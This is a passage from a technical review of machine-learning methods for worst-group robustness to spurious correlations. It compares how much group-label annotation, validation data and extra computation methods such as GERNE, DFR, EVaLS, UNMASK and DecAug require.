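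The table compares GERNE with the strongest competitors at each level of annotation. LISA uses attribute labels to choose which examples to blend for training. CnC uses no annotations and also starts from an ERM model. All scores are worst-group accuracy.

| Labels in training | Labels in validation | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 69.6 |
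| yes | yes | LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.7 |
| yes | yes | GERNE | 90.2 | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| no | yes | DFR | 89.0 | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| no | yes | CnC | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| no | yes | GERNE | 90.2 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
| no | no | DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 |
| no | no | CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| no | no | GERNE | 89.9 | 74.2 | 63.1 |

Removing GERNE's training labels but keeping the validation labels does not lower accuracy on Waterbirds, but lowers it by 5.7 points on CelebA and 3.7 on CivilComments. These drops are probably slightly overstated, because Asaad and colleagues follow SubpopBench in choosing the fully labelled models by their test scores. With no labels at all, GERNE is level with ERM on CivilComments, and its lead over DFR on CelebA is well within its standard deviation of 2.5 points.

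Asaad and colleagues produced only the GERNE scores themselves. They copied the other scores, mostly from Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench, and used the same pretrained networks, so the backbones should match. CnC's scores must come from another source, since SubpopBench doesn't include CnC.

Copying also introduced discrepancies in the GERNE paper's CivilComments results. The paper lists labelled ReWeight at 65.3%, while Yang and colleagues report 72.5%, and it lists DFR without training labels at 63.9%, while they report 66.5%. The table above uses Yang and colleagues' figure for DFR. With the correct ReWeight score, GERNE's lead over that method shrinks from 9 points to 2.

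Li and colleagues reported that NSF, their method from the same year, reached 79.5% on CivilComments without group labels in training. That is higher than any labelled score in the table, but they used their own baselines. NSF also scored below GERNE on CelebA when only validation labels were available, and no method leads on all three datasets.

### When the labels matter most

GERNE's results on three further datasets show that the value of labels depends on how well a reference model's confidence reveals the rare group. In a ten-class Colored MNIST, each digit usually appears in its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually comes with a particular type of image noise. In BFFHQ, the task is to predict age, and most young faces are female. The table shows accuracy across balanced groups for the first two datasets and accuracy on the rare group for BFFHQ.

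| Dataset | Rare examples in training | ERM | GERNE without labels | GERNE with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 0.5% | 35.2 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 5% | 82.2 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1 | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4 | 56.5 | 62.4 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.7 | 70.9 | 77.1 |

On Colored MNIST, the labels add at most about one point. An ERM model relies so strongly on colour that its least confident predictions are nearly all on digits with a colour unusual for their class. Asaad and colleagues tested GERNE using only the 28 or so least confident images. All of these were bias-conflicting, and GERNE still reached about 70%, although the training set has 249 bias-conflicting images in total. On the other two datasets, the labels add 5 or 6 points. Object categories and faces are harder to learn than digits,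 so an ERM model is likely to also be unsure about many ordinary examples, which would then end up in the inferred minority.

The method still matters more than the labels in these experiments. LC, an annotation-free method, scored 71.3% on the most biased version of Colored MNIST, while Group DRO scored 63.1% with labels. Both figures come from the paper that introduced LC, where the researchers had no reason to tune Group DRO especially well. With labels, GERNE beat ordinary balanced sampling by 7.3 points on BFFHQ, but the score counts only the rare group, which GERNE can deliberately over-represent.

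Attribute labels add little when groups are rare mainly because their class is rare. Two of SubpopBench's chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, show this. Both use race and sex as attributes, and the task in both is to predict whether a patient has any disease. In CheXpert, about 90% of the images belong to one class, and the attributes hardly correlate with the label. Group DRO scores 74.5% on the worst group with attribute labels and 74.7% with the classes as its groups, while ERM without attribute labels scores 41.7%, so grouping by class provides the entire gain. In MIMIC-CXR, where the classes split about 60 to 40, Group DRO scores 67.4% with the classes as its groups, slightly below ERM's 68.6%, and 74.4% with attribute labels.

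CelebA has both problems. Blond men carry 0.9% of the training weight and make up about 6% of blond people, so balancing the two classes raises their share of the weight to only about 2.9%. Balancing the four groups raises it to 25%. This explains why class balancing lifts Group DRO to 68.3% on CelebA, well above ERM, and why adding attribute labels improves it much further.

Even with full labels, worst-group accuracy can stay low when a group is rare, because labels can direct a method to that group but don't add examples to it. In CXRMultisite, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another, and the smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images. ERM reaches 98.3% average accuracy by almost never predicting pneumonia, but its worst-group accuracy is 0.0%. Group DRO also has a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% without training labels. With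 them it reaches 19.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.7, and the best method that uses labels reaches 27.8%.

Labels are of even less use when the test contains combinations that training lacks. In NICO++, a larger successor to NICO with 60 classes and six contexts, Yang and colleagues removed the rarest combinations of class and context from the training data. Under the most favourable selection, ERM scored 37.6% on its worst group and Group DRO, which uses labels, scored 37.8%. LISA reached 42.7% with labels, but so did Mixup, which blends training images without using attribute labels. Each combination has only 50 test images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 2 points. DecAug was designed for this kind of shift, and the SubpopBench results give no reason to expect labels alone to help with it.

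## How many group labels are still needed, and who supplies them

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to select a model by worst-group accuracy. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) make this point about LfF and JTT in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, and add that the results are very sensitive to the settings chosen this way. Creager and colleagues say they also needed group labels for validation in their CivilComments experiment, where they used them to pick a constant classifier as EIIL's reference model. According to Qiu and colleagues, almost all debiasing algorithms assume that a balanced validation set is available for extensive tuning.

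To keep comparisons fair, some papers deliberately use group labels to select models, even for methods designed to work without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy. The resulting scores show what a method can achieve when group labels guide the choice of settings, but a user without labels might not find those settings.

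The labelled validation sets are also fairly large, at 12% to 40% of the size of the training sets. Yang and colleagues list 1,199 images for Waterbirds, 19,867 for CelebA, 24,278 comments for CivilComments and 82,462 sentence pairs for MultiNLI.

### Stopping by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost without group labels to decide when to stop training. They computed several validation metrics throughout the training of many models and stopped each model where a given metric was best. They then compared each model's worst-group test accuracy at that point with the highest it reached at any point, which can only be found with the test labels. The table shows the loss in points for two of the metrics, with standard deviations.

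| Dataset | Stopping by overall accuracy | Stopping by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 18.6 ± 12.0 | 5.0 ± 6.3 |
| CheXpert | 30.9 ± 24.9 | 0.4 ± 0.8 |
| CivilComments | 13.7 ± 9.5 | 3.2 ± 5.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 5.1 ± 6.3 | 0.9 ± 1.0 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 19.9 ± 26.0 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.9 ± 3.3 | 1.5 ± 3.0 |
| Average of these six | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 10.2 | 2.4 |

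Worst-class accuracy needs only the class labels, which every classification dataset has. Its advantage over overall accuracy is largest where one class dominates. A CheXpert model that put every patient in the larger class would have an overall accuracy of about 90% but a worst-class accuracy of zero. On MetaShift, where the two classes are almost equally common, the two metrics do about equally well. Much of the 15-point loss therefore comes from class imbalance and has little to do with shortcuts.

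Some individual models also lost much more than the average. No stopping point can beat the oracle, so a loss is never below zero. An average loss of 5.0 points on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 6.3, therefore means that at least one model lost about 13 points or more. On CXRMultisite, the X-ray dataset from two hospitals, the loss in worst-class accuracy was 6.9 ± 10.7 points, so at least one model must have lost about 23 points or more.

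Worst-class accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy when the rare group is a small part of its class. Men make up about 6% of blond people in CelebA. Suppose blond is the weaker class, and an early checkpoint classifies 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men correctly, while a later one classifies 90% and 80% correctly. Accuracy on the blond class is 91.7% for the early checkpoint and 89.4% for the later one, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would keep the early checkpoint, which misclassifies 60% of blond men.

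If half the blond people in the validation set were men, the same two versions would score 67.5% and 85%, and selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor the better one. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced in this way, which probably explains why selecting by this metric lost only 0.8 points there. The metric would be less reliable if the validation set had the same skew as the Waterbirds training data.

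Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels may be unnecessary for validation with a good selection metric, since removing them lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average across all methods. That average comes from their experiment on when to stop training, which did not cover the choice of hyperparameters. Their main comparison did cover it, and there removing validation group labels on CelebA lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points for Group DRO and 11.9 for ReWeight, even though both already used only class labels in training. Someone who suspects a rare group inside a large class could therefore lose much more than 2 points without these labels.

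Model selection can also be unreliable when labels are available. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores on the Follicles dataset did not reliably predict test scores, even with the true labels of the spurious attribute. With labels inferred by SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions behind a model's predictions, selection was about as arbitrary as picking a model at random, possibly because SpRAy had found a different spurious correlation. Group DRO and DFR were less affected than a correction method with many interacting settings, because they have fewer settings to tune.

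### Retraining the last layer on a few labelled examples

If a labelled validation set is needed for tuning anyway, it can also be used for training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR on this basis:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training data, without group labels.
2. Take a group-balanced subset of the validation data, keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others.
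3. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on this subset, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

Retraining the last layer can work only if the biased network has already learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds models on pictures of the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the standard data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When they removed all the bias-conflicting examples from training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey images, so the biased networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

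In their artificial data, Qiu and colleagues found a likely mechanism for the improvement from retraining the last layer. Separate sets of neurons learned the core and the spurious features, and retraining mainly reduced the weights on the spurious set. The improvement was greatest when they used a small amount of group-balanced data.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy for methods that use different numbers of group labels. SSA (spread spurious attribute) is Nam and colleagues' method.

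| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | validation set, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SSA | validation set, for training and tuning | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| DFR | validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

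Averaged over the four datasets, JTT scores 77.4%, SSA 81.3%, DFR 81.5% and Group DRO 82.0%. DFR uses the same labelled examples as JTT and gains about 4 points by training on them. Group DRO also requires labels for the whole training set, but scores only half a point higher than DFR.

DFR trains on even fewer images than the validation set contains. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's validation set as in its training set, there are about 170 of them, and each balanced subset holds about 680 images. Most of the annotation work is finding those men. Because hair colour is already labelled, annotators could record gender for only the roughly 3,000 blond people and a few hundred others, and skip the remaining 16,000 or so.

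Balanced data can sometimes be made without annotators. Kirichenko and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on images of objects placed on random backgrounds. The classifier then relied less on backgrounds and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary images. Someone still had to know that the background was the shortcut and cut out the objects.

DFR cannot recover a core feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, which was either another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit always agreed with the label, the models had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still recovered the core feature well for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the correlation was 99%,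 retraining worked for all three.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that DFR can improve performance on the worst group in medical data but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer changes how much the network uses each feature, but not the features themselves.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tried to reduce the number of labels further in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. Their method, SELF, retrains on examples where the final network and an earlier version of it disagree most. It needs no group labels for retraining and reaches 91.6% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, but it was still tuned on labelled validation data.

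### Spreading a few labels to the rest

SSA trains a network on a small set of examples labelled with the spurious attribute, then uses it to predict the attribute for the unlabelled training examples. It then runs Group DRO, treating the predicted attributes as real annotations.

The attribute network trains on the labelled examples and on its own confident predictions for unlabelled ones. It becomes confident about common groups first, so training on all of these predictions would bias it against the rare groups. SSA therefore sets a separate confidence threshold for each group, and raises it for the common groups until each contributes no more examples in total than the rarest. If the rarest group has 5 labelled examples and 45 confident predictions, a group with 20 labelled examples can add only its 30 most confident predictions.

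Nam and colleagues split the unlabelled data into parts, train a network on some of them, and use it to predict the attributes of the rest. They repeat this until every example has a predicted attribute, so no example is labelled by a network that trained on it. Splitting the data improved results but requires several training runs.

SSA's scores in the table use group labels for the full validation set. Nam and colleagues also tried it with 5% of those labels, which is 993 on CelebA and 4,123 on MultiNLI, and report worst-group accuracy similar to Group DRO with every example labelled. At CelebA's usual proportions, 993 images would include eight or nine blond men. SSA also uses these labels for tuning, where misclassifying one more man would lower that group's measured accuracy by more than 10 points. The result is encouraging, but a sample this small could easily be unrepresentative.

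*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes POTER, a more recent method that needs even fewer examples on Waterbirds. It reweights the training data using a small reference set. With about 60 reference images, around 1% of the training and validation data, it reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy, but this result also relied on group-labelled validation data for model selection. The reference images need accurate class labels too, since mislabelling 30% of them lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 82.5%.

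The POTER paper also tests a version without group labels, which uses the whole validation set as the reference and average validation accuracy for tuning. It concludes that this version can work well when the validation data are representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets that condition, but anyone collecting such a validation set for a new problem would first have to know what to balance.

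### Inferred environments for validation

EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), which *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* introduces, removes group labels from validation as well as training. It starts from a network trained by ERM and splits the validation data into two halves:

1. In one half, rank the examples of each class by their loss, and keep the $k$ with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest.
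2. Retrain the last layer on these examples.
3. Divide the other half into two environments with EIIL, and split each environment by class.
4. Try several values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the model whose accuracy in its worst environment is highest.

The low-loss examples should come mostly from the majority groups and the high-loss ones mostly from the minority groups. The paper derives when such a selection can be exactly balanced. It assumes that within a class, the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities follow one normal distribution for the majority, with mean $\mu_{\text{maj}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{maj}}$, and another for the minority. If the minority's outputs vary at least as much as the majority's, suitable cutoffs always exist. Otherwise, the minority's share $\varepsilon$ of the class has to satisfy

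$$\varepsilon \ge \text{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}} - \mu_{\text{min}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{min}}^2)} - \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\text{min}}}\right)$$

where $\text{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. With standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 and means 3 apart, a minority share of 1.8% is enough to meet this condition. With means only 1 apart, the minority would have to make up 31% of the class. The method therefore needs a network that treats the two groups very differently, just as EIIL needs a biased reference model. The formula also doesn't give the right cutoffs, so EVaLS has to find $k$ by validation.

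The paper compares EVaLS with a version that uses true group labels for validation. UrbanCars is a dataset of car images with more than one shortcut, at least one of which has no labels. All scores are worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 47.4 ± 2.3 | 18.7 ± 2.0 |
| EVaLS | none | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |
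| EVaLS, labelled validation | tuning | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.5 ± 1.7 |
| DFR | training and tuning | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 2.2 |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 73.1 |

Replacing the validation labels with inferred environments changes accuracy by at most 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The CelebA result is the most persuasive because on Waterbirds EVaLS benefits from retraining on a balanced validation set.

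EVaLS thus does without group labels on these three datasets, but it still needs the information they would have supplied. As its paper acknowledges, EVaLS does not contradict Lin and colleagues' impossibility proof, because it does not try to identify which attribute is spurious. It reduces a trained model's reliance on whichever feature the model uses most. If that feature were the core one, the inferred environments would favour the wrong settings, and a user without labels would have no warning.

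The user also has to know in advance that the data contain a suitable shortcut. The paper excludes CivilComments and MultiNLI because EIIL's environments barely differ there. In the CivilComments class that has a minority group, that group's share differed between the two environments by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 50.5 for one class of Waterbirds. Measuring this difference requires the true group labels, so a user could not run the same check on a new dataset without them.

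Labels can nevertheless make tuning worse if they cover only one of several shortcuts. In another experiment, the task was to recognise an object in the top half of an image. The bottom half contained either a digit or an item of clothing, in red or green, and both its type and its colour correlated with the label. DFR received labels for the type but not the colour. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, DFR scored about 35 points lower than with labels for both. EVaLS did better than both DFR with the partial labels and a version of EVaLS tuned on those labels.

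Groups can also be inferred from a model that has finished training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, alters the training images slightly and records which predictions change. Predictions on bias-conflicting examples change far more often, because the network has fitted those examples individually instead of by a shared rule. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.3% with ordinary training, 80.8% when the data were rebalanced by this signal, and 85.8% when they were rebalanced by the true groups, so the signal closed 82% of the gap. The method uses no group labels at any stage and doesn't require finding the right time to stop training the first model.

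### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also produce the annotations. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use one to write rules that sort texts into groups:

1. Show GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, batches of training texts without their labels. Ask for surface patterns that the task does not require, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
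2. Have a second language model check each rule, send faulty ones back for repair, and remove near-duplicates.
3. Run the rules on 5,000 training examples, and keep those that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
4. Edit texts so that a rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. Keep the rule if the edits make the classifier less confident in the label associated with that pattern.
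5. Use the remaining rules to form balanced groups, and train a new last layer on them as in DFR.

On MultiNLI, one rule checks whether the second sentence contains a negation word, and another checks whether the two sentences share more than half their words. Of the ten rules that passed the statistical tests, nine affected the predictions of BERT, but only six affected the predictions of RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. The groups worth labelling can therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

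On CivilComments, the rules covered six of the eight demographic identities that crowdworkers had marked, all but male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried simpler ways of finding rules and applied the same retraining to each.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| Language model, without the checks | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
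| Single words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

The checks account for much of the gain. Without them, the language model's rules did little better than a list of insults.

UNMASK scored 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached using DFR with hand-made labels. But Ravuru and Srivastava took the 70.1% from the earlier paper, where ERM also scored lower. Compared with ERM in the same paper, DFR with hand-made labels gained 14.5 points and UNMASK gained 12.9. The 71.8% excludes one of UNMASK's ten rules, which failed a stricter test. With all ten, UNMASK scored 70.7%.

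The groups were less useful with other training methods and tasks. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a method that gives less weight to examples a simple biased model can already classify, the list of insults scored 69.3% and UNMASK's rules scored 66.0%. On sentence pairs, retraining only the last layer gave no improvement over ERM. Methods that retrained the whole network with the same rules did better, raising BERT's accuracy on HANS, which tests for misleading word overlap, by up to 12.6 points.

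One full run on sentence pairs cost $9.54 in language-model fees, mostly for the edited texts. Once the rules exist, applying them to more data costs almost nothing. Marking eight identities by hand in each of CivilComments' 24,278 validation comments takes about 194,000 yes-or-no judgements. Ravuru and Srivastava give no price for the CivilComments run, which produced nearly three times as many candidate rules, but it was probably still far cheaper than manual annotation.

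The cost argument for annotation-free methods is weaker when a short rule can detect the spurious attribute. In MultiNLI, for example, the standard groups depend on whether a sentence contains a negation word, which a program can check for free. When labels cost only a few dollars, a user has little reason not to get them and use a method such as DFR. It is still difficult to know which attributes to label.

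In UNMASK, the language model supplies most of that knowledge. It receives a definition of the task and instructions to identify patterns that are not essential to it, so its general knowledge replaces an annotator's judgement about what is spurious. People could dispute the model's judgement. For example, one of the CivilComments rules matches words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing that pattern lowered the predicted probability of toxicity more than removing any other. This shows that the classifier relies heavily on insults, but whether it should depends on what counts as toxic. People also still have to check the output. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited texts had kept their correct label.

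These savings are limited to shortcuts that someone can express as a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples that can't be expressed this way. The background in a bird photo is another, because no short test on pixel values can recognise a lake. Rules can also mislabel examples: a search for the word "white" intended to find mentions of race would also match comments about the White House. Stromberg and colleagues' analysis shows how quickly such errors can fill a small group with examples that don't belong in it.

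## Extra parameters, training runs and restrictions on the model

Methods that don't use group labels usually train a second network instead. This takes extra computing time, but the user can delete the second network after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one. DecAug trains only one network, but its extra layers must run on every new image.

The table shows what each method adds to a single ERM run. The labels column excludes the validation labels that most of these methods used for tuning. "Temporary" means the item is not needed after training.

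| Method | Labels needed | Added parameters | Extra networks | Training runs | Extra cost per prediction | Settings to tune | Restrictions on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | group of every training example | one weight per group (temporary) | none | 1 | none | step size for group weights, group-size adjustment, penalty on large parameters | must not fit the training data completely |
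| IRM | environment of every training example | none | none | 1 | none | penalty strength, when the penalty starts | none |
| DecAug | context of every training example | two branches, two extra classifiers, a larger final classifier | none | 1 | both branches and the larger classifier | three loss coefficients, perturbation length | needs a feature layer to branch from |
| EIIL | none | one value per training example (temporary) | reference model (temporary) | 2 | none | length of reference training and of the search, plus the final method's settings | reference model must rely on the shortcut |
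| LfF | none | none | biased network (temporary) | 2, side by side | none | $q$ in the biased network's loss | biased network must learn the shortcut first |
| JTT | none | none | first model (temporary) | 2 | none | length of the first run, weight on its errors | first model's errors must be mostly bias-conflicting |
| Representation-based sampling | none | none | reference model (temporary) | 2 | none | number of clusters, plus IRM's settings | features must cluster by the shortcut |
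| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | groups of a small held-out set | none | none | 1, plus ten fits of the last layer | none | penalty on the last layer's weights | features must include the core feature |

None of the eight methods requires a particular network architecture. Most of the restrictions are on what the network has learned, which is harder to check in advance.

### DecAug's extra layers

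Bai and colleagues do not give the sizes of DecAug's branch layers, so any parameter count is only an illustration. Their PACS network, a ResNet-18, produces 512 features per image. If each branch is one linear layer that maps these to 512 new features, it has a weight for every pair of input and output and an offset for every output, or 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 parameters.

| Part | Parameters | Needed for predictions |
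|---|---|---|
| Category branch | 262,656 | yes |
| Context branch | 262,656 | yes |
| Category classifier | 3,591 | no |
| Context classifier | 1,539 | no |
| Final classifier, with 1,024 inputs | 7,175 | yes |
| Ordinary last layer, no longer needed | −3,591 | – |
| Net addition | 534,026 | 528,896 remain |

The rest of the ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, so DecAug would make it about 5% larger. If each branch instead had its own copy of the network's last convolutional stage, the second copy alone would add 8.4 million parameters, or 75%.

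The relative increase also depends on the backbone. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues used for Colored MNIST has two hidden layers of 390 units and about 306,000 parameters. Two linear branches of matching width would double that number. The number of contexts has much less effect, since each new one adds only 513 parameters to the ResNet-18 version. The training split for NICO's animals has 20 contexts, which would require 8,721 more parameters than three contexts, so the main burden of using a detailed set of contexts is the annotation.

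DecAug's final classifier takes the joined features from both branches, so both presumably have to run on every test image. The separate category and context classifiers are used only to train the branches, so the user can delete them after training. Predicting from the category branch alone would remove about half of the added parameters, but a version of DecAug trained without joining the features scored 1.8 points lower on PACS.

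The 5% increase in parameters adds little to prediction time because the new parameters are in linear layers, which use each weight once per image, while convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions. A ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for a standard 224-by-224-pixel image, and the linear branches and larger classifier would add about 530,000, or 0.03%.

An annotation-free method that trains a second ResNet-18 on PACS and then deletes it would require roughly 4 quadrillion multiplications for the extra training run. This assumes 100 passes over about 7,500 images, with each training step taking about three times as much computation as a prediction. DecAug's extra layers would reach that total only after nearly 8 billion predictions, so for most users the extra training run would require more computation than DecAug's permanent layers.

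### Gradients of gradients

DecAug's orthogonality loss makes each training step more complicated because the loss depends on gradients. Ordinary training computes how a loss changes with each weight. Reducing the orthogonality loss also requires computing how the gradients it depends on change with each weight, which is a second derivative.

A single weight is enough to show the difference. Let a branch multiply a feature $z$ by a weight $w$, and let the loss be half the squared difference from a target $y$. Then

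$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(wz - y)^2, \qquad G = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = w(wz - y), \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial w} = 2wz - y$$

With $w = 2$, $z = 1$ and $y = 1$, the gradient $G$ is 2 and grows three times as fast as $w$, a rate that ordinary training never needs. Raising $w$ to 2.01 therefore raises $G$ to about 2.03.

For one 512-by-512 branch, a full table of such rates would have about 134 million entries per image. Standard software avoids building it by recording how it calculated the gradient and then differentiating that record. One training step can go as follows:

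1. Run the images through the backbone, both branches and the category and context classifiers.
2. Work backward from the two losses to the shared features, and record the calculation. This gives both gradients for the orthogonality loss. It also gives the direction of the perturbation, because the calculation passes through the context features on the way.
3. Perturb the context features and run the final classifier.
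4. Add up the losses and work backward through the whole network, including the recorded gradient calculation.

The backbone still runs forward and backward once, as in ordinary training. The extra computation is only in the branches and classifiers, so it should be modest if they are small. But the software must be able to differentiate every operation in those parts twice, which some fast implementations of network layers do not support.

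IRMv1 also penalizes a gradient, but this one is much simpler to calculate. The dummy multiplier acts only on the network's outputs, so a short formula gives the gradient directly from those outputs and the labels. When Creager and colleagues timed both methods on Colored MNIST, ten runs took 2.20 minutes with IRM and 2.18 with ERM.

### EIIL on Waterbirds

EIIL adds one assignment value for each of Waterbirds' 4,795 training images. It also needs a reference network, here a ResNet-50, which has about 23.5 million parameters with a two-output last layer. The count of assignment values is equal to 0.02% of that number.

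Searching for the environments takes little computation because the reference model is frozen. Creager and colleagues pass the training set through it once and keep only the outputs. The 20,000 search steps use these stored outputs instead of running the network again. Afterwards, the user needs only a list of which images belong to which environment, and can discard it after the final training run. The finished classifier is the same size as one trained by ERM.

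On one Tesla P100 graphics processor, EIIL took 4.737 hours, about 76 seconds (0.4%) longer than Group DRO's 4.716 hours. The difference is small because the reference model trained for one pass through the data and the final model for 300. If every pass took equally long, the reference model accounts for about 57 of the 76 seconds and the search for most of the rest.

The relative overhead was much larger on Colored MNIST, where the networks are tiny. Ten runs of EIIL took 6.6 minutes, three times as long as IRM. The reference model trained for as many steps as the final one, so each model probably took about 2.2 minutes over the ten runs, and the search took the other 2.2. Creager and colleagues conclude that the relative overhead shrinks as the problem gets larger. This is true of the search, but the reference model's share depends on how long it trains. These timings date from 2021, and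 newer hardware would change the absolute times more than the proportions.

### Second networks in other methods

JTT also trains its two models one after the other. Between the runs, it only has to keep a list of the examples the first model got wrong. If it gives these examples more weight by repeating them, the second run gets longer. A first model that relied only on the background would misclassify 240 Waterbirds images, and including each one 19 times would give 9,115 images per pass, nearly twice the original number.

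LfF trains its two networks at the same time, so both must fit in memory. Gradient descent with momentum stores three numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient and a running average of past gradients. For a ResNet-50, these take about 280 megabytes at four bytes per number. LfF needs twice that, plus memory for the intermediate results of both networks. After training, the user keeps only the debiased network.

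Le and colleagues stress that representation-based sampling trains no additional parameters and that its clustering takes little time compared with EIIL's search, but they give no timings. On a dataset like Waterbirds, neither the clustering nor the search would add much computation. Assigning 4,795 images with 2,048 features each to eight clusters takes about 79 million multiplications per round, about 2% of what a ResNet-50 needs to process a single image.

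Training the reference model can add far more time. Training one on Waterbirds for the full 300 passes just for this purpose would roughly double total training time, compared with EIIL's increase of 0.4%. Anyone who already has a trained ERM model can skip this step and only has to extract its features and cluster them. The final run may also be shorter, since on Colored MNIST the two inferred environments together would contain 22,500 images instead of 50,000.

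These methods also differ in how much access to the reference model they need. EIIL and JTT need only its outputs, so the reference could have a different architecture from the final model, or even be a hand-written rule. Representation-based sampling needs the internal features, so it can't use a model that the user can only query. It also takes more storage. Saving 2,048 features for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images takes about 1.3 gigabytes, while EIIL would store one output per image. Le and colleagues define their minority set for two classes and leave tasks with more classes to future work.

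Last-layer retraining needs no second network. DFR passes the validation images through the frozen network and then works only with their features. For a ResNet-50 with two outputs, it retrains 4,098 of 23.5 million parameters. It averages ten retrained layers into one layer of the original size, so prediction takes no more computation than before. If an ERM model already exists, computing time is a minor concern and the main requirement is the group-labelled validation data.

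### Resampling instead of redesigning

If the whole training set has group labels, a user can change how often each group appears during training. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, recommend trying such methods first because they need no new layers and usually no extra settings. They found that recent comparisons of debiasing methods for images often left out undersampling (also called downsampling) and upweighting (reweighting by group size).

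Bias Mimicking keeps the data that undersampling would discard by building a separate version of the dataset for each class. Each version keeps all images of one class and discards images from the others until every class has the same mix of the spurious attribute, such as background. Within each version, the attribute is therefore independent of the label.

On Waterbirds, the waterbird version would keep all 1,113 waterbirds, of which 95% are on water. To match that proportion, it would keep all 184 landbirds on water but only about 10 of the 3,498 on land. The landbird version would keep all 3,682 landbirds, all 56 waterbirds on land and about three waterbirds on water. Together, the two versions include every training image, while undersampling would use only 224 at a time.

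Each version trains one output that separates its class from the rest. The outputs are trained on differently sampled data, so their scores are not comparable. Qraitem and colleagues therefore train an ordinary last layer on the original data to make the final predictions, without letting it change the features underneath. The finished network is the same size as an ordinary one. The only other extra step is calculating how many images to keep, which takes seconds and is done once per dataset.

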